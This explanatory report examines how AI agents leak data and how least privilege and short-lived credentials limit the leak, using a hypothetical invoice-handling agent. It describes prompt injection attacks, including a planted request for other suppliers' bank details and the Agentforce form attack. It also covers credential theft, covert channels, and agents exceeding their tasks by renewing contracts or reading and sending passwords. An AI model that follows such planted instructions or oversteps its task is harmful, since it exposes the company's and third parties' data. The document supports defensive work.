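# Least privilege and just-in-time access as defences against data exfiltration through AI systems

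## How does data leave through an AI system?

Data exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data out of the system that should hold it. Two common controls against it limit access. Least privilege gives each user or program only the access its task requires, and just-in-time access grants that access for one task or short period, then removes it. Companies applied both to employees and ordinary software before they had AI agents. An agent makes exfiltration harder to prevent because it may read confidential records, take in text written by strangers and send messages outside the company, all within a minute and with nobody watching.

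### An accounts agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions as well as write text. Suppose a company's accounts department uses one to handle invoices, which suppliers email to a shared mailbox. For each invoice, the agent reads the message, looks up that one supplier in a database and emails a reply. The database holds 50,000 supplier records, 100 MB in all. Each record is 2 kB, about a page of plain text, which is enough for an address, bank details and payment terms.

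The model produces text and cannot open a mailbox by itself. Some of that text is a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. A program around the model, which OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then produces another call or finishes. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, similarly define agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop on a person's behalf. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, distinguish retrieval tools, which only fetch information, from execution tools, which change something in the outside world. The accounts agent has two retrieval tools, for the mailbox and the database, and one execution tool, which sends email.

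The harness presents a credential to the service behind each tool, which the service checks before answering. A credential is a secret or signed token that the service accepts as proof of who is asking and what they may do. Its scope is the list of resources and operations it permits. Permission to read any supplier record is a wide scope, while permission to read only the record of the supplier who sent this invoice is a narrow one. An agent's reach is all the data it could read with the access it holds or can obtain. Egress is traffic that leaves a system or network. The accounts agent's egress is its replies to suppliers and, unless the company runs the model on its own machines, every prompt sent to the model's provider.

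A valid credential can allow an AI agent to do things its task doesn't call for. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep being processed. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. An attacker who wants data exploits the same gap between what the credential allows and what the task requires.

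### Prompt injection

Suppose one invoice contains, besides the amount due, a sentence asking for other suppliers' bank details in the reply. If the agent complies, it has fallen to prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in content a model reads and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The agent is now hijacked, meaning that an attacker steers it while it still runs under its own valid permissions.

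The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection", and in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) he explains that it alludes to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since warned against taking the comparison too far. Programmers can write a database query so that the engine never treats a user's input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model receives a single run of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) regardless of where each part of the text came from. For example, a job applicant can hide a line in a CV telling a recruiter's screening model to approve it, and the model receives that line in the same stream as the recruiter's instructions. Developers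 can mark untrusted passages, train models to rank the user's instructions above anything else, and screen for suspicious phrases. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't create a boundary between instructions and untrusted text, and David C thinks it quite possible that no measure ever will.

Developers also cannot simply forbid an agent to take instructions from what it reads, because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, much useful behaviour depends on it. An agent asked to summarise one entry in a bug tracker may sensibly summarise a second entry that the first depends on, and a tool's documentation is itself a set of instructions. Even if a model refused unauthorised requests 99% of the time, an attacker who kept trying could eventually get one through.

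In an early test, reported in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) planted instructions for a fictitious banking agent to email a customer's details to an outside address. Across 16 banking tasks, an average of around 20% of attacks succeeded. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, so the figure is only of historical interest. The test design is still instructive because the attacks targeted data that the agent had already read while doing its legitimate task. Most of the models leaked balances and addresses but not passwords. The attacks succeeded most often when the legitimate task also involved extracting data or authorising something, so that the planted request resembled it.

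Newer models have not solved the problem. Within ten days in July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways. One attack targeted a browser assistant, and another used an agent's stored memory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces all four attacks to one shared flaw. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August criminals were building tools to plant instructions in content that agents read.

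### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about a company that sold time on shared computers. The company gave its compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

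Hardy rejected the obvious fixes. Having the compiler refuse that one file name would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and having it refuse the whole directory would block users who had good reason to write there. He thought the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. He preferred to use capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, which they could do only if they already had one.

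The accounts agent is in the same position as the compiler. A supplier can email the agent but has no right to query the database. The company gave that right to the agent. When the agent acts on a sentence in the supplier's invoice, the database receives a valid credential and returns the data. The logs look normal too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. Because the audit logs show a trusted agent doing its work, the attack takes longer to detect.

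The agent's problem is worse than the compiler's in one respect. Hardy's compiler wrote its statistics in one place in the code and its debugging output in another, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model processes the invoice and the user's instructions together before it produces a tool call, and the call carries no record of which sentence led to it unless the surrounding software keeps one. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with the agent's tools. Ordinary software outside the model then has to enforce the limits. One rule David C recommends, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, would reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, a supplier's invoice could at most make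 the accounts agent look up that supplier's own record.

### Three kinds of compromise

An attacker who steals an agent's credential can take data without hijacking the agent. Agents prove their identity to services with keys or tokens, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that these are easy to steal when an organisation leaves them unchanged for long periods, shares them among several agents or stores them carelessly. The thief can then query the supplier database from another machine, if the database accepts connections from there. These queries don't pass through the model or its harness, so they aren't stopped by training the model to resist injection or by a harness limit on how many records the agent may fetch. The traffic may also bypass the network where the company inspects the agent's egress. The database's own checks still apply, chiefly on the credential's scope and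 whether it has expired.

An attacker may also take over the server that hosts the model. That server holds the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and the text passing through the model. Its memory can also hold system prompts, users' conversations and keys to other services, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, which describes a flaw disclosed in 2026 in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computers. The figure in the title of ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) is an estimate from the security firm Cyera. An intruder on the accounts agent's model server sees every invoice and supplier record that the harness puts into a prompt, and doesn't need to query the database. Even if the agent's access is narrow on any one day, the intruder collects more data with every invoice the agent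 handles.

Leaked credentials can turn one compromise into another. A hijacked agent that can read a file of keys may send them out, and keys found in a server's memory work elsewhere until they expire. This is one reason OpenAI advises keeping long-lived credentials out of the text the model sees.

### Three exits

Tool calls are the most direct way for data to leave an agent. An email tool is the obvious example, but Willison notes that any tool able to make a web request can send data in that request, even if its purpose is to load an image or query another service. These tools may not look dangerous individually. OpenAI's guide recommends reviewing tools in combination, because an agent that can both read sensitive data and send anything outside can disclose that data.

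Prompts and files also leave whenever the model runs at an outside provider. In normal use, a harness on a company's own computer may send the provider the user's request, retrieved documents and the results of tool calls. This becomes a leak, even without an attacker, when the material includes something the company never agreed to share. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that failed to find a configuration file, read far more of the computer's settings than it needed, and sent production passwords to an outside AI service over 10 sessions. NordLayer, a security vendor, found the leak.

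Data can also leave through the model's output, even when the agent has no tool for sending it. Software that displays a reply may contact an outside address to show a link or an image, and that contact can carry data. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at Zenity Labs used this route against Salesforce's Agentforce agents. They put instructions into a public form for prospective customers. When an agent later processed the entry, it queried customer records, and the displayed output leaked company names and deal sizes despite a Salesforce safeguard meant to prevent this. The attacker stole no credentials and never logged in. Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August 2026. Zenity said an attacker could have requested any data the agent's query tool could reach, so the possible loss depended on how much the agent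 could access.

Output can also leak data without such a trick when the attacker is the person who reads the reply. The accounts agent replies to whoever sent the invoice, so if a dishonest supplier planted the instruction, the agent emails the stolen details to an approved address. An intruder on a compromised model server may also use the replies as a covert channel, which signals data through something not intended to carry it, such as word choice or timing.

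### What a leak needs

In all these cases, whatever the attacker controls must be able to reach the data, there must be a way out, and the way out must have enough capacity for the data in the time available.

Willison similarly argues that an agent is open to data theft if it has the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that an agent should have at most two of three similar properties in one session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Meta's third property includes the ability to change things as well as to send data. The accounts agent has all three, so under Meta's rule the company would have to accept mail only from senders it trusts, keep the agent away from sensitive records, or restrict and check its replies. Meta presents the rule as a supplement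 to least privilege, and neither list was meant to cover everything. Untrusted content explains how an outsider gains control of an agent, but a credential thief or an intruder on a server doesn't need it, and neither list addresses how much data is exposed.

The amount of data matters most when the attacker has compromised a server. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider an attacker who is already on the server and can send the weights out only over the network. The defender inspects the format of all outgoing traffic, so the attacker must hide the weights in normal replies. The time needed is the size of the data divided by the usable outgoing capacity. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing on any day, the attacker goes unnoticed for *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a leak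 that takes 10 days escapes notice about nine times in ten, and one that takes 300 days about one time in twenty. The size of the weights therefore helps the defender, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also observes, although the very large number of replies users expect each day helps the attacker. A supplier record's size doesn't help the defender, because at 2 kB the record fits in one ordinary email.

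Least privilege mainly limits which data an agent can reach. It can also close a way out by removing a tool the task does not need or limiting the addresses a tool may contact. Just-in-time access shortens the period in which a credential can be used to fetch data. Neither limits how much data can leave through a channel the task requires, and neither can take back data the agent has already read. With both in place, the accounts agent might have access to a single record for the minute or so it takes to process one invoice. An attacker who hijacks the agent during that minute can still read the record and email it out.

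## How much access can least privilege take away from an AI agent?

To cut the accounts agent's access to a single supplier record, the company has to work out what each task needs. If it grants too little, the agent can't finish the task, and any extra access gives an attacker more to steal.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege. In one of their examples, an airline might let a reservation clerk make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but not print a full passenger list. The accounts agent likewise needs to look up suppliers it can name, but doesn't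 need to list them all.

Saltzer and Schroeder also held that a system should start from no access and add permissions, rather than start from full access and add prohibitions. A mistaken refusal is noticed quickly because it stops somebody's work, whereas a mistaken grant may go unnoticed because nothing in normal use reveals it.

### From the access matrix to roles

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described permissions as a matrix. Each row is a domain, meaning a context in which a program runs with particular powers. Each column is an object that needs protection, such as a file, and each cell lists what that domain may do to that object. Part of the matrix for the accounts department might look like this:

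| | This supplier's record | The other 49,999 records | Outgoing email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk | read, write | read, write | send to anyone |
| Accounts agent, with standing access | read | read | send to anyone |
| Accounts agent, limited to one invoice | read | none | reply to this supplier |

Least privilege means deleting every entry that the current task doesn't need.

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems store only the filled ones. They can store them by column, as an access control list on each object naming who may use it, or by row, as capabilities, the tokens that Hardy wanted the compiler's users to hand over. Capabilities suit short tasks because the company can give an agent a token for one record without adding the agent to that record's list and removing it afterwards.

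The matrix is hard to fill in because it is so large. A company with 200 employees and 50,000 supplier records has 10 million cells for that database alone. Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn (1995) described the usual solution, role-based access control, in which administrators attach permissions to a role, such as accounts clerk, and then assign people to it. According to *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, a project page from NIST, the US standards institute, the model became predominant because it reduces the cost of administration.

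The drawback is that a role includes every permission its members might need on any day, so a clerk answering one email still has access to every supplier. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) explains that companies accepted this because resetting a person's permissions for each task would take too much staff time and coordination.

Many companies now give agents access in the same way. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it is quick and the job seems to need only reading. The job later grows to include fixing the problems the agent finds. Instead of redesigning the role, the team adds write access and ends up granting more than it intended. Some agents have no roles at all. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes an access control system for agents, describes current practice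 as all or nothing, which makes users trust an agent with more than its task requires.

### Permissions for one task

An agent's task usually arrives as text, which software can read before the work starts. Noyan argues that this makes it practical to set permissions for each task, because a program can predict them from the request in milliseconds, whereas an employee would have had to file a ticket and wait.

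*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) formally defines the access an agent receives for a task *t* as a set of pairs (*s*, *x*), where *s* is a tool that *t* needs and *x* is an operation that *t* needs on that tool. The system grants the pairs when the task starts, and they expire when it ends. An invoice task would need three pairs: read the mailbox, read the supplier database and send email.

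These pairs would stop the accounts agent from deleting records or opening the payroll system, but they would not protect the other suppliers' data, because permission to read the database covers all 50,000 records. Limiting the agent's reach requires a third element specifying which record it may read and, for email, which address it may write to. *AC4A* sets permissions for individual resources in this way.

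When an agent works for a person, its permissions should also depend on who that person is. *Authorization for AI Agents* defines those permissions as the overlap of three sets: what the agent may do, what the person may do, and what the task requires. The system denies anything outside the overlap.

Suppose staff can ask the accounts agent questions, and it may read all 50,000 supplier records. A clerk who handles 3,000 Scottish suppliers may read those records and also staff expense claims. When the clerk asks about one supplier's payment terms, the overlap of their permissions is the 3,000 Scottish records, and the task narrows it to that supplier's record. Without the rule, the clerk could use the agent to read about suppliers elsewhere, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. If the agent instead took on all the clerk's permissions, it could also read the expense claims,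 which it doesn't need and an attacker might exploit. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, likewise treat a task's permissions as part of the user's authority, within limits set by the organisation.

Least privilege also works for groups. Okta, which sells identity software, recommends working out what everyone in the audience is allowed to see before the agent retrieves anything. An agent answering in a shared channel then never fetches the chief executive's salary if anyone there isn't allowed to see it, so it doesn't have to filter the salary out afterwards.

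To apply the rule, a service must identify the person the agent is acting for. Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent is using its own identity, a user's permissions or some mixture. A database that receives only the name "accounts agent" with each request cannot compute an overlap. Invoices are also difficult because they arrive in a shared mailbox and no employee has asked for anything. The rule David C recommends covers this case by using the permissions of the supplier who wrote the email.

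### From 100 MB to 2 kB

When an invoice arrives by email, the harness can apply all this before the model runs. It matches the sender's address to a supplier and obtains a credential for that supplier's record alone. The data the agent can access in the database falls from 100 MB to 2 kB, a cut of 99.998%. If the invoice contains a planted request for other suppliers' bank details, the model may issue the query, but the database will reject it. An attacker who forges a supplier's address can still obtain that supplier's record.

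Least privilege reduces an agent's access only as far as the agent's credential restricts it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this policy correctly but issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver the message to anyone. Similarly, if the harness allows the agent to read only one record but gives it a credential for the whole supplier table, the agent can still reach 100 MB.

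How an agent does a task also affects how much access it needs. Suppose the accounts agent has to check whether any two suppliers share a bank account, which can be a sign of fraud. It could read all 50,000 records and compare them, or it could have the database compare them and return only the matches. If a system accepts the first plan and grants exactly the permissions it requires, the agent gets access to the whole table, even though the system has granted no more than the plan needs. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look first for a plan that does the job well enough with the permissions it already has, and to ask for more only if there is none. They add that a test that fixes the plan in advance cannot detect excess access caused by the choice of plan.

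### A test on 600 office tasks

Noyan measured how much access a per-task system removes across varied office work, using 600 tasks from Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. A language model wrote the tasks for a fictional company with six departments and a written security policy. A separate step then labelled each task with the fewest permissions it needed from a list of 15. After disagreements were settled, the labels agreed almost perfectly with a human-reviewed sample of 60 tasks (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.967 out of 1).

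The study's 15 permissions are weighted by risk. Four high-risk permissions, including reading a database, count three points each; eight medium-risk ones count two; and three low-risk ones count one. The baseline is an agent that holds all 15 permissions on every task, which gives it 12 + 16 + 3 = 31 points of access.

The system grants a permission only if three layers allow it:

- The role ceiling is a fixed list of what each department may ever use.
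- The task classifier is a small language model, RoBERTa-large, that reads the task description and estimates how likely it is that the task needs each permission. High-risk permissions require a higher score than low-risk ones.
- The banned combinations are rules against holding certain pairs of permissions together, such as reading a database and making web requests.

Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested the system on the other 100. The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the weighted access, leaving an agent with about 11 of the 15 permissions on average. The ceiling and the classifier together removed 84.4%, leaving between two and three. The classifier removed 78.3% of the access that the role ceiling had left, which is a baseline closer to how companies work now.

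These percentages count every permission the system took away, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan therefore also reports how often tasks lost at least one permission they needed, which was 23% of the time with the ceiling and classifier in place. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be eight percentage points higher or lower. The ceiling contributed very little beyond the classifier in this test. Only two tasks lost a permission to the ceiling that the classifier had granted, and both needed it.

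The classifier was better at avoiding unnecessary access. Used alone, it left an average of 4.9 points of access per task, about half a point of which was unnecessary.

Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for using such a system to block requests in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a permission they need, and precision, the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, should average at least 0.90 across the 15 permissions. No configuration met both conditions. The strictest setting of RoBERTa-large reached a precision of 0.941, but 27% of tasks lost a permission they needed. Its most generous setting reduced that share to 16%, but precision fell to 0.832. Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model from 2025, with six worked examples in its prompt. At its most generous setting, 10% of tasks lost a needed permission, and precision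 was 0.697.

Noyan thinks the list of permissions is now a bigger problem than the classifier. Reading a database is a single permission whether the data is a list of office addresses or everyone's bank details, and this permission accounted for 34% of the weighted excess. Splitting it by sensitivity would let the system grant the harmless part. This explains the excess convincingly, but not the missing permissions, which were spread almost evenly over 12 of the 15. Noyan reduced both problems by replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed allowlist, which raised precision to 0.940 and cut the share of tasks that lost a permission from 21% to 18%, not counting the role ceiling's effect.

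The 84.4% figure measures permissions, not how much data the agent can read. If a task requires looking up one supplier and the system grants permission to read the database, the study counts that decision as correct, even though the agent can now read all 100 MB. Limiting access to individual records would require additional controls. The tasks are also synthetic, and the classifier was trained on the same six departments it was tested on, so the results may not carry over to a company with different work.

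### The cost of withholding too much

Noyan regards a missing permission as the safer error, because it delays a task and gives an attacker nothing. It is safer only while people leave the controls in place. If the accounts agent handled 200 invoices a day and lacked a permission it needed for 23% of them, it would stop 46 times, and an employee would have to approve the missing access each time.

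Saltzer and Schroeder thought protection had to be easy enough that people would routinely use it correctly. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, warn that people reject burdensome controls or switch them off. Microsoft describes how a team grants an agent a broad "Owner" or "Admin" role to get a stalled pilot working and never goes back to reduce it. Withholding too much access can therefore leave an agent with more than a well-chosen role would have given it.

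Agents can be designed to ask people for approval less often. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting the agent explore with limited access, so that it can work out what it needs and make one request, and letting an approval cover later calls that belong to the same decision. Zhang and colleagues propose AgentSandbox, in which a temporary agent handles each task and a separate component gives it only the personal data the task requires. If it is unclear whether the component should release something, the agent can ask the user to justify the release.

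Many agents may not need a classifier. The 23% comes from varied requests across six departments, where the system had to predict what each request would involve. The accounts agent does nearly the same thing with every invoice, so its owner can write down the permissions once and leave only the supplier's identity to fill in. Prediction is more useful for a general assistant that may have to book a meeting and then analyse sales data.

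### Banned combinations

Noyan's third layer has three rules. An agent that can read a database may not make web requests or send external email, and an agent that can read uploaded files may not make web requests. Each rule removes the permission the agent could use to send data out. The two database rules have exceptions for departments whose written duties require the combination.

Behind the classifier, these rules contributed nothing, because the classifier never granted a banned pair. To see whether they would help if it failed, Noyan removed the classifier and applied them to everything the role ceiling allowed:

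| Department | Weighted access removed | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 28 of 90 |
| Security | 11.5% | 20 of 90 |
| Engineering | 11.5% | 9 of 150 |
| Customer Success, Finance, Legal and Compliance | 0% | 0 of 270 |

Across the three departments, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks were harmless by the rules' own standard, because they would never have used both permissions in a banned pair. The 28 blocked tasks in Data and Analytics all needed to make web requests, and none needed to read an uploaded file. But every department's ceiling includes reading uploaded files, and the rule bans combining that with web requests, so the whole department lost web requests.

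Noyan concludes that software should enforce these rules while the agent works, letting it use either permission but blocking the other once it has used one. The study did not test this approach. It should block far fewer legitimate tasks, but the agent still holds both permissions, so the protection depends on a monitor that an attacker may be able to bypass.

The exceptions matter more for the accounts agent. Finance is exempt from the rule against combining database access with external email, because the fictional company's finance staff write to auditors and vendors. A dishonest supplier needs that combination to obtain someone else's bank details. A rule about types of tool cannot block it without stopping the department's work, so protection has to come from limiting which record the agent reads and whom it writes to.

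Rules of this kind also cover only one agent at a time. Parisel (2026) points out in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access. Agents can also influence one another. If the accounts agent can write to a folder that a payments agent reads, an attacker who hijacks the first may be able to steer the second. Parisel's method draws a graph of these connections, keeps those that span sufficiently distant or sensitive parts of the company, and counts the permissions of every agent that a given agent could influence. The estimate is deliberately cautious, since a connection on the graph doesn't mean that an attack along it would work. But the graph does show how the accounts agent's own credential could cover 2 kB while its reach, meaning all the data it can obtain, is much larger.

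### Excess permissions in agent skills

Some of an agent's excess access comes from add-ons such as skills. A skill is a reusable package for doing a particular job, usually with a description, written instructions and sometimes scripts. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for tracking periods of concentrated work. If a user asks for a chart of the past week, the agent needs only to read some local records and draw the chart. But the skill also instructs it to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with the computer's network settings and command history.

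Wu and colleagues call a sensitive action excessive if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the task can be completed without it. Sending a report to an outside address is legitimate if the user asked for that, but excessive if the user wanted only a local summary. A scanner that labels whole skills as safe or malicious cannot make this distinction.

The SkillScope system first maps the steps in a skill's instructions and code, and picks out actions that may go beyond the skill's stated purpose. For each of these actions, it writes user requests that would lead to it, then runs the skill twice in an isolated environment, once as written and once without the action. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did what the user wanted.

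On 200 skills that people had labelled by hand, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 with excessive actions and wrongly flagged six of the other 100, for an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 94.53%. Wu and colleagues then ran it on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. It flagged 6,590 (just under 10%) for excessive actions, and a manual check of 300 of these found that about 94% were correct. In most cases the excess came from the written instructions, alone or together with the code. Because the requests were generated from the skills themselves, the figure shows how many skills can exceed a plausible request but is weak evidence of how often they do so in daily use.

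Wu and colleagues also compared two remedies on 249 legitimate tasks. When they deleted the excessive actions, the agent could complete only 57.83% of the tasks, because an action that is excessive for one request is often essential for another. SkillScope instead puts a condition in front of each action so that the agent performs it only when the request requires it. With these conditions, the agent could complete all 249 tasks, and occurrences of excessive actions in the tests fell by 88.56%, from 472 to 54.

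This is a much better result for legitimate work than Noyan's, but the protection is weaker because SkillScope writes its conditions into the skill's instructions and relies on the agent's own model to follow them. Some of the 54 remaining cases occurred because the model missed a condition in a long, complicated context. An attacker who has hijacked the agent could also tell it to ignore the condition. An agent with no credential for the supplier database cannot query it, even if an attacker has hijacked the agent.

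### When the task text is hostile

Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much access if an attacker has tampered with the task description it reads, and calls trust in the classifier the strongest assumption in the study. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the study did not measure how often such an attack would succeed.

The classifier sets the permissions before the agent opens any document, so an instruction hidden in a web page or file that the agent reads later comes too late to add to them. This protects an employee who types a request in their own words. It does less for someone who pastes in text from elsewhere, and it may not help the accounts agent at all. That agent's work begins with a stranger's email, and if the classifier reads the email, an attacker could have written part of the classifier's input.

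Zhou and Zhang handle this case better by distinguishing text that informs a decision from text that has the authority to change what the agent may do. Suppose a user has permitted an agent to send a report to a partner company's contact, without naming the contact. The agent can use a trusted directory to find out that the contact is Alice. But if a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, the agent should not follow it, because the document has no authority to add a recipient. Some policy systems already make this distinction. Conseca derives its rules only from sources that the designer has marked as trusted, and Progent requires approval before a policy can expand.

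For the accounts agent, the company would decide in advance that the agent may access one supplier record and reply to that supplier. The invoice would determine only which supplier. A planted request for the whole table could then influence what the model tries to do, but the system would not grant more access because of it. Restricting an untrusted source to short answers is not enough by itself. Zhou and Zhang note that a one-word "yes" when asked whether a draft is approved for release can be enough to let confidential data out.

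If the classifier is deceived anyway, the role ceiling still applies. When an attacker controls the task description, the ceiling's 27.9% is a safer estimate than 84.4% of how much access is removed. The Finance ceiling leaves 19 of the 31 points, including reading the database and sending external email. An accounts agent protected only by the classifier and the ceiling could therefore still be made to send out other suppliers' details. To prevent this, the database itself would have to restrict the agent to one record.

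## What does just-in-time access limit, and what does it leave open?

To keep the accounts agent to one supplier's record at a time, software has to issue a new credential for each invoice and let the old one expire. If the agent handles 200 invoices a day and each takes a minute, it has live access for 200 of the day's 1,440 minutes, or 14%. A thief who finds an old credential is therefore much less likely to be able to use it. Just-in-time access doesn't help against an instruction planted in an invoice, because the agent reads the invoice while its access is live.

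### One request, step by step

Many of these systems build on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. An authorisation server issues a signed access token, and the service that holds the data checks it. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how to apply OAuth and related standards to agents. Their document is a draft submitted to the IETF, the body that sets most internet standards. For one invoice, the sequence could run as follows:

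1. The harness proves its identity to the authorisation server with a short-lived identity document.
2. It asks for permission to read supplier 4,172's record.
3. The server compares the request with the company's policy, which might require that an unprocessed email from that supplier is in the mailbox.
4. If the policy allows the request, the server issues a signed token. The token names the agent, the database, the permitted operation and an expiry time, perhaps 60 seconds away.
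5. The harness sends the token with its query. The database checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token is meant for that database, then compares the query with the token's scope and with any rules of its own.
6. The database returns the record. The token expires soon afterwards, unless the company revokes it sooner.

The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the authorisation server determines what the agent has been granted, while the service holding the data checks whether the token is valid there and whether policy allows this particular call. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that authorisation should be decided at each tool call, because a broad credential granted at the start of a session implicitly allows everything that follows.

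How quickly a company can revoke a token depends on how the database checks it. A database that verifies the signature by itself doesn't need to contact the authorisation server, but it will keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires. If it checks every token with the server, revocation takes effect immediately, but queries are slower. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, think the delay is usually worth accepting. Kasselman and colleagues also describe sending services alerts to discard tokens they have already accepted. The choice hardly matters for a 60-second token, but it could determine whether revocation works at all for one that lasts all day.

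### The first credential

The first step is circular because the harness must prove its identity to get a token, and the usual proof is itself a secret. If the company stores that secret in a configuration file, the harness has a standing credential that can obtain all the temporary ones. Engineers call this credential "secret zero", and Palo Alto Networks' *What Is SPIFFE* warns that the whole arrangement fails if it is poorly protected.

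SPIFFE, a set of specifications for identifying running programs, avoids secret zero through attestation, in which the issuer checks facts about the program and its machine instead of asking for a secret. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how this works in SPIRE, software that implements the specifications. A small helper program on each machine first proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider. It then downloads the list of identities that programs on that machine may have. When the harness asks for an identity, the helper uses the harness's process number to look up facts about it, such as which user account is running it. If the facts match an entry on the list, the harness receives a short-lived identity document. It can use this to authenticate to a database, a cloud provider or a store of other secrets, as CNCF TAG Security's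 *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* notes.

The document can be a certificate with a matching private key, or a token. SPIFFE advises using the certificate whenever possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can present it as their own.

Attestation shows which program is running but not what it will do next, a limit that Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) call critical in *AI Identity*. When instructions in an invoice hijack the accounts agent, the harness is still the right program on the right machine, so it keeps receiving identity documents. An intruder who can start a program that matches the facts on the list will also receive one.

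### Trading a token for a narrower one

Suppose the clerk who handles the 3,000 Scottish suppliers asks the agent about one of them. The harness can exchange the clerk's token for one that covers only that supplier. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, sets out the standard procedure. The harness sends the clerk's token to the authorisation server, specifies the service and scope needed, and may add a token of its own. In the standard's main example, the new token lasts 60 seconds.

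If the new token names only the clerk, which the standard calls impersonation, the database cannot detect that an agent is involved. With delegation, the token also names the agent in a separate field, so the database can allow only what both are permitted to do and log which agent acted. If one agent hands the task to another, the field can list them all. However, under the standard, services are to base their decisions only on the clerk and the agent now acting, and the earlier agents are listed only for information.

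Some details of the exchange affect how much an attacker could reach. A request that lists several scopes and several services covers every combination of them. If the harness needs only to read from one of the database and the mailbox and write to the other, it should make two separate requests, because a single request for "read" and "write" at both would cover twice the access it needs. The server should also authenticate the harness before any exchange, because otherwise anyone who stole the clerk's token could trade it for others. The standard lets each deployment choose whether to require this. It also doesn't link the clerk's token to the agent's, so revoking the clerk's may leave the agent's working.

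A service may pass a token among several internal programs, and any of them could leave a copy in a log file. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the service exchange the original token for a transaction token, which is tied to one transaction and its details. Someone who finds a copy of the transaction token can't use it to start a new transaction or change the amount in the old one.

### How much can leave before a token expires?

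Let *D* be the amount of data a token permits its holder to read, *r* the rate at which data can leave, and *T* the time left before the token expires. The most that can leave using that token is

loss ≤ min(*D*, *r* × *T*).

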